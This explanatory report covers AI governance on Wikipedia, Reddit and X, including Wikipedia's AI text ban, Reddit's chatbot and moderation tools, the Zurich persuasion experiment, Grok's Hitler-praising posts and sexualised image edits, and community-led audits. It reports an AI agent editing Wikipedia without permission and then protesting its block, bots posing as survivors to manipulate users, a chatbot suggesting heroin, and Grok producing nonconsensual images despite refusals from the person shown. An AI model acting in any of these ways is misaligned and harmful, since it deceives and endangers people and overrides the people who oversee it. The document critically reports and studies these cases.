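The Wikimedia Foundation designed Simple Article Summaries for readers who find Wikipedia's articles too long or too technical. It planned a two-week trial on the mobile site, with a short summary at the top of selected articles. Cohere's open-weight model Aya generated the summaries, which carried a yellow "unverified" label, according to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia pulls plug on AI summaries after editors revolt* (2025).

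Editors objected at once and almost unanimously. One, quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash*, predicted "immediate and irreversible harm" to readers and to the site's reputation. The Foundation paused the launch about a day later but remained interested in AI summaries.

The feature conflicted with two of Wikipedia's basic norms. Readers must be able to trace an article's claims to a reliable published source, but the summary was labeled as unchecked. Editors also expect to be able to correct mistakes. According to its MediaWiki project page, *Simple Article Summaries*, the Foundation left editing to a later experiment, so editors could not have fixed a mistake in the summary at the top of an article. Another editor argued that individual biases even out when thousands of people work on a text, but that this feature would give one unreliable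 contributor the most prominent place on the page and everyone else no control over it.

The objection about control is the stronger one, because a more accurate model would not have resolved it. The Foundation stopped the trial before measuring anything, so it produced no evidence about how often the summaries were wrong or whether they helped anyone. Readers with limited English or a learning disability were the most likely to benefit, and the editors who decided the matter may not have been typical of them. In *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 217 users of question-and-answer sites and interviewed 11. They suspect that the most active members favour strict rules on AI, while occasional users would rather let human and machine answers compete.

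### From one sentence to a near-total ban

Editors had already begun to restrict AI writing by other means. In August 2025 they made some obviously machine-written pages eligible for speedy deletion, which skips the usual week of discussion. On November 24 they adopted a short guideline that language models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It did not cover machine-written paragraphs added to existing articles, and many editors regarded it as a placeholder (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

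More ambitious proposals had failed. The administrator Chaotic Enby explained in Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026) that contributors agreed on the need for change but found each draft either too vague or too rigid. On March 20, 2026, they accepted a broader rule, by 40 votes to 2 according to Maiberg's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* and 44 to 2 according to other reports. A few dozen people thus set a rule for everyone who writes for English Wikipedia, which is how the site makes many of its rules.

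Wikipedia's *Writing articles with large language models* is a guideline, which editors should generally follow but which allows exceptions, though news reports usually call it a policy, a slightly stronger status. It prohibits using a model to generate or rewrite article content, apart from translation and limited help with one's own prose. The March text let a model suggest "refinements" to an editor's own writing, but the version in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), published a week after the vote, allowed only "basic copyedits".

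Wikipedia's information page on large language models explains where editors draw the line:

| What an editor does with a language model | Status on English Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and punctuation in their own paragraph | Allowed, after human review |
| Splits an overlong sentence of their own | Allowed, after human review |
| Rephrases their own paragraph throughout | Prohibited |
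| Generates a first draft to correct later | Prohibited, even in draft space |
| Translates an article from another language's Wikipedia | Allowed, under a separate guideline |
| Looks for repetition or contradictions in a long article | Allowed |
| Checks the grammar of a comment in a discussion | Allowed |
| Generates the comment itself | Not allowed, and others may strike it out |

The ban also lets editors remove text that is certainly or almost certainly machine-written without first finding a false sentence in it. Whoever added the text must show that it meets Wikipedia's standards. The reason is that a chatbot can produce in a minute an article that takes a volunteer an afternoon to verify. This is reasonable when the text's origin is clear, as when an editor admits using a chatbot, but according to the information page the origin is very often unclear.

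The rule is weakest on translation. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes OKA, an organisation that relied mostly on low-paid contractors in the Global South and had them paste articles into popular chatbots. Its instructions told contractors to check that the meaning had not changed, but a translator who checks only whether the English reads well will miss claims that the original never made.

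### How editors enforce it

Most enforcement is manual. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes how volunteers start with suspicious phrasing, open the cited sources to see whether they support the text, and look through the same person's other recent edits. They are supposed to talk to that person before assuming the worst, and they can take a case to a public noticeboard. In an article about the beetle *Estola albosignata*, volunteers found a machine-written passage that cited real German and French sources, but neither supported the text, and the French one was about a different organism.

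Mismatches between claims and their cited sources are now more typical than invented books. Sage Ross of Wiki Education, a nonprofit that supports Wikipedia assignments at universities, said at a panel in September 2026 that models can state correct facts and suggest relevant sources but usually fail to connect a particular claim to a particular source. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) reports that the art historian Oliver Wunsch said every flagged student text he had checked failed Wikipedia's sourcing standard in at least one place. This only partly supports the reasoning behind the ban, because a teacher who looks hard for a sourcing error in a student's article will often find one, and Wunsch did not report how often unflagged work had the same fault.

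Wikipedia relies partly on software to identify AI text. Since December 2025, a filter has logged edits that may contain it, and another added in September 2026 looks for citations that may have come from a chatbot. The site's visual editor now also warns people who paste text containing a chatbot's metadata, but it doesn't catch text if someone has removed the metadata first.

Wikipedia editors do not accept an AI detector's score, however high, as sufficient grounds for speedy deletion. The guideline also rules out sanctions based on style alone, because some people write like a language model.

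Wikipedia editors treat autonomous software more strictly. The site has required human approval for bots since 2002. InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026) reports that editors blocked an AI agent called TomWikiAssist for editing without permission, and that it then published posts complaining of discrimination against AI. This report, however, is concerned with discrimination against people.

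### Reddit Answers in a forum for doctors

Reddit Answers is a chatbot that draws on posts from Reddit. In October 2025, a user reading a thread in r/FamilyMedicine on the mobile app saw links to "Related Answers" that the forum's members had not written. One, about managing pain without opioids, suggested kratom, a plant extract that the US Food and Drug Administration warns against because of the risk of liver toxicity, seizures and addiction. The chatbot also suggested heroin. 404 Media reported in *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* that moderators of medical forums could not opt out.

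Moderators could have deleted the advice if a member had posted it, but Reddit placed it beside the thread, where they could neither remove nor correct it. Readers might have assumed that a medical forum endorsed it. The design also removes context, so a remark that makes sense in a forum where drug users compare experiences can become a recommendation in one where people look for medical guidance.

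Reddit later said it would stop showing related answers on sensitive topics. That dealt with the most dangerous cases, but the company still decided which topics were sensitive. Forums about law, bereavement or immigration could have equally good reasons to refuse the feature, and an off switch for moderators would have let each forum decide.

### A model that interprets the rules

Reddit gave moderators more say over Rules Hub, a moderation tool it was testing in 2026. Its predecessor, Automod, acts on words and patterns that moderators specify. According to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026), Rules Hub uses a language model to judge whether a post violates the "intent" of a rule. Suppose a forum bans medical advice and someone writes, "My doctor doubled my dose and I finally slept." A word filter might look for "dose", whereas the model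 has to judge whether the writer is recommending anything.

Moderators still write the rules. They can have the tool flag a suspected violation for review or remove it automatically, try a rule on old posts before activating it, and read logs of what the tool did and why. Reddit tested the tool with moderators from more than 700 communities and then offered it to newly created ones. The tool is optional, and Reddit has said it is not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated forums.

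Moderators responded on r/modnews, where Reddit tells moderators about changes. One wrote that "Automod is load bearing" and that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their forum's eight rules. Another told Reddit to stop fixing things that were not broken. Reddit's vice president of community conceded that Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing Automod but said that moving forums over remained the goal. These comments come second-hand from Scott's *Reddit mods*, a news brief that appears to be partly machine-written, and they include only two moderators' views.

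Their worry is still well founded, because the new tool is optional only while Automod exists. If Reddit retires Automod, a forum whose rules the model misapplies will have to rewrite them until the model applies them correctly, or go back to checking everything by hand. The model would have particular difficulty with forums where members use reclaimed slurs, since the audited moderation tools matched community members' own judgments poorly.

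### The undisclosed experiment on r/changemyview

Outsiders can also override a community's rules. On r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The forum bans undisclosed AI-written comments, but researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 of them from November 2024 to March 2025, posing as ordinary users. They wanted to test whether a language model could persuade people. They told the moderators only afterwards, and the moderators told the members in April 2025.

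The accounts used invented identities to suit the argument. One claimed to be a male rape survivor, one a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second model first estimated the recipient's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts to tailor the argument to them.

Besides breaking forum rules, the experiment fabricated the experiences of a rape survivor and a Black man, and readers give weight to such first-hand accounts. This misrepresented both groups and gave members a reason to doubt the next real survivor who spoke up. The researchers argued that their question was important and that asking for consent would have spoiled the test, since people argue differently when they know they are arguing with a machine. That may be true of consent from each participant, but the researchers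 could have asked the moderators or recruited volunteers for a separate discussion site.

A draft of the study reported that the AI comments changed minds several times as often as human ones. After the protests, the team dropped its plans to publish, and the university issued a warning to the lead researcher. Like the moderators, Reddit opposed the experiment. It banned the accounts that were still active and threatened legal action. Reddit had detected many of the fake accounts, but the moderators did not know about the experiment until the researchers told them.

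### How many communities have rules about AI

To find out how common such rules are, Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024), in *AI Rules?*, collected the posted rules of more than 300,000 English-language subreddits. They followed 227,737 of these from July 2023 to November 2024:

| | July 2023 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All subreddits with a rule about AI | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Largest 1% of subreddits with a rule about AI | 8.4% | 17.1% |

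The overall share of subreddits with AI rules is small partly because only about a third of subreddits post any rules. In the wider 2024 collection, 4,251 of the 99,969 subreddits with rules (4.3%) had one about AI. The researchers used a language model to label the rules, after refining its instructions until its labels closely matched human labels on a sample. The figures are two years old and omit unwritten norms, so they probably understate how many communities restrict AI today.

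About 55% of the AI rules banned AI outright, 24% banned it only in some circumstances and 18% required disclosure. Rules were most common in forums about art and celebrities and rarer in support groups. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that close-knit groups may rely on informal norms instead. Communities that gave a reason for their rules cited low quality and low effort more often than ethics or accuracy.

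Site owners also make rules. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular social media platforms and found that just over two-thirds explicitly addressed AI content. Most of these focused on labelling it and removing material that already broke other rules. That approach does not address a forum's objection that AI art takes no effort.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured hostility between people in 25 subreddits. The researchers collected 931,640 posts and kept 335,647 after removing deleted, empty and very short ones. In 21 communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, 30.0% of the posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in four general AI forums. In the pro-AI communities, 67.2% of toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI, while in the general forums, 67.5% of toxic posts attacked AI systems and companies.

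Zhang and colleagues chose the 21 communities because they are devoted to the dispute over AI, so the 30% figure does not represent the average Reddit user's feelings about AI or a typical forum that has banned it. The study found that both sides used reporting, voting and copyright claims against each other, so moderators who enforce an AI rule can expect some false reports.

### Who bears the burden of a ban

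A uniform ban on AI text can put more of a burden on contributors who find it harder to write polished English. An engineer in Jakarta may know more about a volcano than any native English speaker on the site but need help turning her notes into encyclopedic English. A dyslexic contributor might rely on a model to reorganise a paragraph. Wikipedia's guideline allows both to use a model to correct spelling, but not to rephrase what they have written. If a workplace imposed such a rule, lawyers would ask whether it had a disparate impact and whether a less restrictive rule would serve the same purpose.

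Wikipedia lets non-native speakers use a model in discussions to check grammar or translate unfamiliar words. In articles, they can write imperfect English and let other editors improve it, as people did before chatbots. This is a workable alternative, but it requires more confidence from newcomers and more work from others. Editors could also let people declare that a model had rephrased their own sourced draft, but someone would still have to check whether the model had changed any claims, and the ban was meant to save editors that work.

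Editors may also be suspected of using AI when they have not. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a Wikipedia editor of 16 years describes being wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article they had mostly written. They complained to the site's arbitration committee and to the Foundation, so far without success. This is only one side of a continuing dispute, but it illustrates how hard it is to prove that one wrote something oneself.

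### What detectors get wrong

The best-known evidence that AI detectors wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others is now out of date. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native English speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors labelled 61.3% of these essays as AI-generated, but they were nearly always right about essays by American eighth-graders.

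The cause was that many detectors of the time relied on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each word)

Perplexity is 10 if the model gives every word a probability of one in ten, and 50 if it gives every word a probability of one in fifty. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity because models usually generate likely words, and prose by people with a small English vocabulary tends to have low perplexity too. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the wording of the TOEFL essays, the share flagged as AI-written fell to 11.6%, so students could avoid a false accusation by having ChatGPT revise their own writing.

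Newer results are much better. In 2024, Yang Jiang and colleagues at the testing company ETS built detectors for AI-generated essays on the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and found near-perfect accuracy with no sign of bias against non-native speakers. The study shows that detectors can avoid this bias, although judging one kind of essay is easier than judging anything that might appear on Wikipedia.

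Wiki Education tested a commercial detector, Pangram, on years of student work for Wikipedia. It flagged nothing written before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, when practically all such work was human. Of 3,078 new articles in the test, it flagged 178, according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. This is good evidence that false alarms are rare overall, but Wiki Education gave no breakdown by first language. When a test of *n* human texts produces no false alarms, a standard approximation gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at the 95% level:

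highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

With 1,000 human-written articles, that would be 0.3%. If only 50 of them came from non-native speakers, that group's rate could still be as high as 6%. Neither result covers disabled writers.

Even when a flag correctly identifies AI text, the student whose work was flagged may not have added it. Whitney Lew James, who teaches writing at the University of Notre Dame, found that some flags on her students' work came from AI text that was already in the Wikipedia articles they were editing. Wiki Education's instructors therefore treat a flag as a reason to start a conversation with the student.

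### Who could say no

The volunteers' position differed from case to case:

| Case | Who introduced it | Could volunteers refuse? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's AI summaries | Wikimedia Foundation | Only by protesting | The Foundation paused the trial |
| Wikipedia's ban on AI text | Volunteer editors | They wrote the rule themselves | Editors enforce it |
| Reddit Answers | Reddit | No | Reddit limited it on sensitive topics |
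| Rules Hub | Reddit | Yes, while it is optional | Reddit is extending it |
| r/changemyview experiment | University researchers | No, because nobody told them | The team did not publish |

Wikipedia's editors had no formal veto over the summaries, but they prevailed. The Foundation depends on donations and on their unpaid work, and Wikipedia's free licence allows anyone to copy the articles and continue them elsewhere. Reddit also depends on unpaid labour, but its moderators cannot take a forum's archive and audience with them when they leave. Stopping work is one of the few ways they can put pressure on the company. Volunteer moderators at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, went on strike in 2023 over its AI policy.

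However, not everyone affected by these decisions has the power that editors have. Readers who might have wanted simpler summaries had little say in the trial, and people who struggle with written English are at a disadvantage in a debate made up of long written arguments. The Foundation could test summaries that editors can correct and readers choose to open, which would meet the main objection and show whether anyone benefits. Reddit could let moderators turn Reddit Answers on or off and keep Automod available to forums that prefer it.

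## Grok's sexualised images and antisemitic posts on X

Reddit's moderators could not switch off the chatbot answers beside their threads, but those answers did not alter members' posts. On X, Elon Musk's social network, any user could tag the chatbot Grok in a conversation and get a public reply. Musk's company xAI, now a subsidiary of SpaceX, built Grok. Within seven months, Grok's public replies spread antisemitic abuse and then sexualised pictures of real people, mostly women and girls.

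### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On July 8, 2025, Grok's account praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked people with Jewish surnames to hatred of white people. The replies were automatic, so nobody at xAI read them before they appeared. The company disabled the account's replies that afternoon and published an explanation on July 12.

xAI attributed the posts to the software that assembles Grok's instructions. An update late on July 7 had accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which stayed active for about 16 hours. By testing the prompt with different lines removed, the company traced the behaviour to three of them:

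- The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- The second told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering.
- The third told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging.

These lines made Grok add more hate speech to threads that already contained it, though they might do little harm in a friendly thread. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and said it would publish the new system prompt.

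xAI's explanation is detailed and plausible, but outsiders could not rerun its tests. A few days earlier, xAI had also added a line to Grok's published system prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It deleted that line on July 8. It is unclear how much each instruction contributed. xAI also described the cause as independent of the underlying language model, which seems to understate the model's role. An instruction to match a user's tone leads to praise of Hitler only if the model will write it and no filter stops it. Google had made a similar mistake with Gemini's pictures, applying a broad instruction to requests it did not suit. Testing Grok's prompt on a few hostile threads would probably have exposed the problem.

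### An editor for other people's photographs

Grok's image generation and editing features became available to all users in December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Popular AI explains in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026) that a stranger could take an ordinary photo from someone's post, have Grok sexualise it and share the result on the same network. Users soon did this to women on a huge scale, and to some children.

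Grok's photo editor did not require consent from the person who posted a photo or from anyone shown in it. The attorneys general of at least 30 US states and territories later asked xAI to let all X users control whether Grok could edit their content, according to *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*, from the D.C. Attorney General's Office.

Grok also published the results on X, so users did not have to find an audience for an abusive picture, as they would after making one in a private editor. The picture could appear directly below the original photo, where the woman's friends and colleagues might see it and other users could get the idea of making their own.

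Virginia alleges in its lawsuit that the companies removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. It also alleges that Grok's published system prompt contained few limits on sexual content and an instruction to "assume good intent". These allegations rely heavily on press investigations, and no court has ruled on them.

X's own risk reports also show that the company paid little attention to the danger. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had not assessed Grok in any of the three annual reports it had produced under the Act. In one of them, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

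X's first substantial response, on January 9, 2026, was to limit Grok's image features on the network to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then use them, and those who did were easier to identify, but a subscriber could still alter a stranger's photograph without consent. Virginia says in its lawsuit that the change "simply made that generation profitable".

### How many images, and of whom

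Three organisations published large counts: AI Forensics, a non-profit based in Paris; the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that has often clashed with Musk; and The New York Times.

| Source | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | Software classified 20,000 images that Grok had posted | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, 81% of whom appeared to be women; 2% of all images showed someone who looked 18 or younger |
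| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | Random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images, classified with the help of software | About 3.0 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children |
| The New York Times | Nine days from December 31 | Software-based estimate for 4.4 million images | About 1.8 million sexualised images of women, or 41% of the total |

CCDH classed 12,995 of its 20,000 sampled images as sexualised and 101 as sexualised images of children. It then scaled these numbers up:

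sexualised images ≈ (12,995 ÷ 20,000) × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

sexualised images of children ≈ (101 ÷ 20,000) × 4.62 million ≈ 23,000

The second estimate is less precise because it rests on only 101 images. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. Vergnolle cites "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is the central estimate, not a minimum. CCDH's definition of a sexualised image also included people in underwear or swimwear, so not every image in its total would be illegal.

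Multiplying AI Forensics' two percentages (0.53 × 0.81) shows that 43% of all images were of women in minimal clothing, close to the 41% in The New York Times. The definitions differ slightly, but the similarity is reassuring because these were separate analyses of the same account.

None of the three counts shows how many images lacked consent. Some may depict invented people or users who uploaded their own photographs. In *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, Dupré (2026) writes of millions of nonconsensual images, a claim these figures do not support. Reuters came closer to measuring consent by examining users' requests. In one ten-minute period in early January, it counted 102 public attempts to have Grok alter people's photographs in this way, most aimed at young women.

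### Why it can count as discrimination

X offered the editor to men and women on the same terms, and nothing suggests the company designed it to target women. In that respect the case resembles disparate impact. Based on AI Forensics' figures, a woman would have been about four times as likely as a man to appear in such a picture (81 ÷ 19 ≈ 4.3) if men and women appeared equally often in the photographs available to users. The real ratio could be higher or lower, because nobody measured how many photographs of each sex were available.

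Harassment law is a closer comparison, because X's users chose the targets. Under US law, an employer can be liable when one worker harasses another if it knew or should have known and failed to act. A woman on X could protect herself only by removing her pictures or leaving, so she got less from the network than a man who could post freely. The images also demeaned women in general by treating any photograph of a woman as sexual material.

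California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the victims of Grok's sexualised images as women and girls, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). Ofcom (2026), Britain's online-safety regulator, presented its wider campaign against intimate images and deepfakes as protection for women and girls. But the public cases rely on laws about illegal content, personal data or consumer protection, not on discrimination law.

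### The case for blaming users

The opposing view is that users committed the abuse and the software was only their tool, just as a camera maker does not discriminate against women when a man uses its camera to spy on them. Calling the image editor discriminatory could also distract from the people who deliberately humiliated someone they knew.

X has held users responsible for illegal content made with Grok from the start. In early January it warned that anyone prompting Grok to make such content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploads it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In November, the company said that the people responsible had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to get around its safeguards. It said it had promptly tightened protections and wanted offenders prosecuted. In July 2026,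 xAI sued a user it accused of generating child sexual abuse material with Grok.

British law also holds users responsible. SCL's *ICO announces investigation into Grok* (2026) notes that creating or requesting such an image has been unlawful since February 6, 2026. Prosecution depends on good evidence, but Dupré reports that the US clearing house for reports of child abuse material found more than 90% of xAI's referrals unusable because they lacked key information.

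X is right that the users acted deliberately and should answer for it, but their guilt does not excuse the product. Unlike a camera, Grok would alter a stranger's picture on request and publish it under her post. The volume of such images in Grok's public replies fell sharply once X restricted the feature, although the same people were still on the network, which is good evidence that the design affected how much abuse took place.

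### What later tests found

On January 14, xAI said that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X also said it would block the generation of such images in countries where they were illegal. Delouya and Gold reported xAI's promise in *Mother of Elon Musk’s son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*, alongside a lawsuit by Ashley St. Clair, who says that Grok made sexual deepfakes of her.

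In the best-documented test, nine Reuters reporters gave the Grok chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They told it that the person shown did not consent, and in many cases that they were vulnerable or would be humiliated. In mid-January, just after the new limits, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%). In late January it did so for 29 of 43 (67%). With samples this small, the fall could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or similar requests.

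These tests used the chatbot itself, whereas Grok's public account on X had largely stopped posting such images. The January change therefore did much more to stop Grok from posting the images in X threads than to stop it from making them. Virginia makes the related allegation that people could still create them through Grok's separate app and website while X told the public that safeguards were in place.

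Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that a Wired investigation in June found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website. Guides to evading Grok's limits were also circulating publicly. The investigation shows a failure to remove stored images, but it does not establish when users made them or how often the current filters fail.

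Ofcom ran a more systematic test in February and March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Ofcom's researchers used their own accounts and devices to examine X and the version of Grok on it. Ofcom's October update on the case gives no results from that test for Grok's image editing. The company says its protections now block any request for explicit images of minors or real people, but no published test of comparable scope supports that.

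### Where the cases stand

Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, blocking Grok within days, but both soon restored access. The other authorities opened investigations, but none had published a ruling or penalty by the dates in the table.

| Authority | Action over Grok | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on January 10 | Lifted the block on February 1, with conditions |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on January 11 | Lifted the block on January 23 |
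| Ofcom | Opened an investigation into X on January 12 | Open, with a narrower scope since October 14 |
| California attorney general | Opened an investigation into xAI on January 14 and demanded on January 16 that it stop | Still under investigation in April, the latest confirmed date |
| European Commission | Opened proceedings against X on January 26 | Undecided on December 3 |
| UK Information Commissioner | Opened investigations into X and xAI on February 3 | Still under investigation in late March, the latest confirmed date |

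The Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users encounter each other's content. X is such a service, but on February 3 Ofcom concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for the investigation into Grok's sexualised images. Ofcom can therefore examine whether X assessed and reduced the risk of illegal images on the network, but it cannot use this case to regulate what Grok generates elsewhere.

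Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the regulator narrowed the case after finding that some unverified accounts could reach age-restricted pornography on X. X fixed that problem, which was unrelated to the reports about Grok. Ofcom set aside the children's safety duties without a finding and kept investigating X's duties on illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. It planned another update before the end of 2026. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases ask a court to restrict access to the site.

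The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can examine both X and xAI, because its case concerns their use of personal data. It first contacted the companies on January 7, according to RPC's *ICO opens formal investigations into X’s data processing regarding Grok AI* (2026). It is investigating whether they processed people's photographs lawfully and built adequate safeguards into Grok's design. This case addresses the lack of consent more directly than Ofcom's does, because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data even if she posted it publicly. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a similar inquiry into X in February on behalf of people in the European Union.

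In California, Bonta demanded in a letter of January 16 that xAI stop creating and distributing the images, citing criminal law on child abuse material as well as state civil law. Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23 under consumer protection statutes, alleging that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards. According to Popular AI, Oregon also alleges that releasing Grok with inadequate safeguards was an unlawful trade practice in itself, whatever the companies had promised. Both suits are unresolved. Private plaintiffs are also suing, some over images allegedly made from photographs of them as children, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*.

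The European Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and limited Grok's risks before deploying it in the European Union. The Commission's €120 million fine against X in December 2025 concerned other matters, including blue checkmarks. Vergnolle argues that Grok belonged in X's risk reports because it is either part of X's service or a related system, and wants the Commission to say so explicitly. Otherwise, a platform could leave its riskiest feature out of its risk assessment.

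An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December 2026. It targets the tool, whereas Britain's February offence targets the person who makes or requests the image. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law before it had enforced the Digital Services Act. The ban gives regulators a more direct rule for future products, but X's duty to assess the risks of its service already applied when Grok began altering women's photographs.

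## Audits run with the affected communities

Some harms are hard to recognise without knowing the people depicted, unlike Grok's sexualised images, which outsiders could recognise and count. An auditor who works from a preset list of groups and harms, usually beginning with race and gender, can miss a festival shown with the wrong caste's customs or a stool that would tip its user over. Several research teams have therefore asked the people affected to choose the prompts, judge the output or report what they find. Their audits revealed problems that a preset list would miss, but there is little evidence that companies fixed them.

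### What South Asian participants saw

*AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) reports a study by a team at Google in which the experts were 36 people with close knowledge of Pakistan (15), India (13) or Bangladesh (8). Each attended two 90-minute focus groups with others from the same country. In the first, they discussed good and bad portrayals of their cultures. They then suggested prompts. The researchers compiled 120 prompts from these suggestions and ran each on two of four image generators. In the second focus group, each participant reviewed four pictures for each of four or five prompts.

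Many of these pictures would have passed a check for "South Asian people", but Bangladeshi participants noticed Hindi text in pictures of Bangladesh's Language Day, which commemorates the struggle for Bengali. In pictures of the country's war of independence, the soldiers wore turbans and looked Indian to them. A Dalit academic, from the group at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, saw that the prompt "A Dalit family celebrating Diwali" had produced an upper-caste celebration, which an outsider would probably have marked correct.

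Some complaints were about what the pictures left out. A Pakistani participant had hoped to see the markets, frescos and old woodwork of Peshawar but got "a dusty street with a few rickshaws". Such streets exist, so a check for factual accuracy would have missed the problem.

These generators are long outdated, and four pictures per prompt are too few to show how often a fault occurs. The researchers also chose which pictures people saw, required participants to know English and did not recruit by caste. They acknowledge that the participants may largely reflect upper-class, urban South Asia. The criticisms about Dalits came mainly from one person, so a slightly different group might not have raised them.

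### Disabled people and the wheelchair

*They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports on eight focus groups with 25 disabled people. Participants complained that the image generators of the time repeated the same stock figure for each disability and mostly showed disabled people as wheelchair users who looked sad, lonely and inactive. They also objected that the equipment was often more prominent than the person, which they called dehumanising. Counting how many disabled people appeared in the images would not have revealed these problems.

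The wheelchair has outlasted those models. Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026), in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, ran 352 prompts 20 times each on 17 generators, including FLUX.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, for a total of 119,680 pictures. Every model mostly drew a wheelchair for "disabled" or "mobility impaired". The researchers also measured how naming a disability changed who appeared:

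representation ratio = frequency of an identity when the prompt names a disability ÷ its frequency when the prompt names none

Older white women were 11.4 times as common among people in pictures of "disabled" people as in ordinary pictures, and 19.6 times as common in pictures of "mobility impaired" people. Young white women were only 0.31 times as common in pictures of "disabled" people as in ordinary pictures. Software labelled age, sex and race, so the exact values are uncertain, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain differences this large.

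This benchmark measures on a large scale what disabled people had already described, but no disabled people judged its pictures. It also leaves out cognitive and intellectual disabilities because they are harder to see. Yet cognitive disabilities are more common than mobility impairments among American adults (13.8% compared with 12.2%), according to figures that Lichtenberg and colleagues cite.

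Their results also show a problem with CLIPScore, a common automated metric for how closely a picture matches its prompt. Pictures with wheelchairs or blindfolds scored highest, so a developer who used CLIPScore to choose between two generators could end up picking the one that produces more stereotyped pictures.

### WeAudit, from comparison to report

Focus groups are slow, and developers may not know what to do with a transcript. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WeAudit*, built a website where ordinary users can audit an image generator and write up what they find. An audit has six steps:

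1. Users explore prompts. For ideas, they can open worked examples from earlier expert audits or see which groups and harms other users have covered.
2. They inspect the pictures, usually by placing the results of two prompts side by side.
3. They reflect on what they see in light of their own lives, and can return to earlier results.
4. They file a report saying what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a better result would look like. They can also tick a box if the problem concerns their own identity.
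5. They discuss one another's reports in a public forum.
6. Other people verify each report by saying whether it is clear and whether they understand the harm.

Comparing pictures from different prompts often revealed problems that a single prompt did not. A participant from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until seeing them beside pictures of "Indian people" that were visibly better in quality.

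In the evaluation, 45 students at an American university audited Stable Diffusion and filed 164 reports, 74% of which compared prompts. Deng's team then recruited 84 online workers to verify the reports and showed the results to ten practitioners who evaluate generative AI in industry. On average, about 80% of the verifiers understood why the person who filed a report saw harm. The practitioners particularly valued the explanations of who might be harmed and why, because a rating alone gives developers little idea of what to change.

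The students could choose any topic but mostly kept to the usual ones. Of the 205 tags they used for affected groups, 37% were about race and 32% about gender. Students who opened more worked examples filed more reports for each prompt they tried, but often submitted close variations on the examples. Keen students may also have done more of both. The study had no comparison group using an ordinary interface, so it can't show how many of these problems the students would have found without WeAudit.

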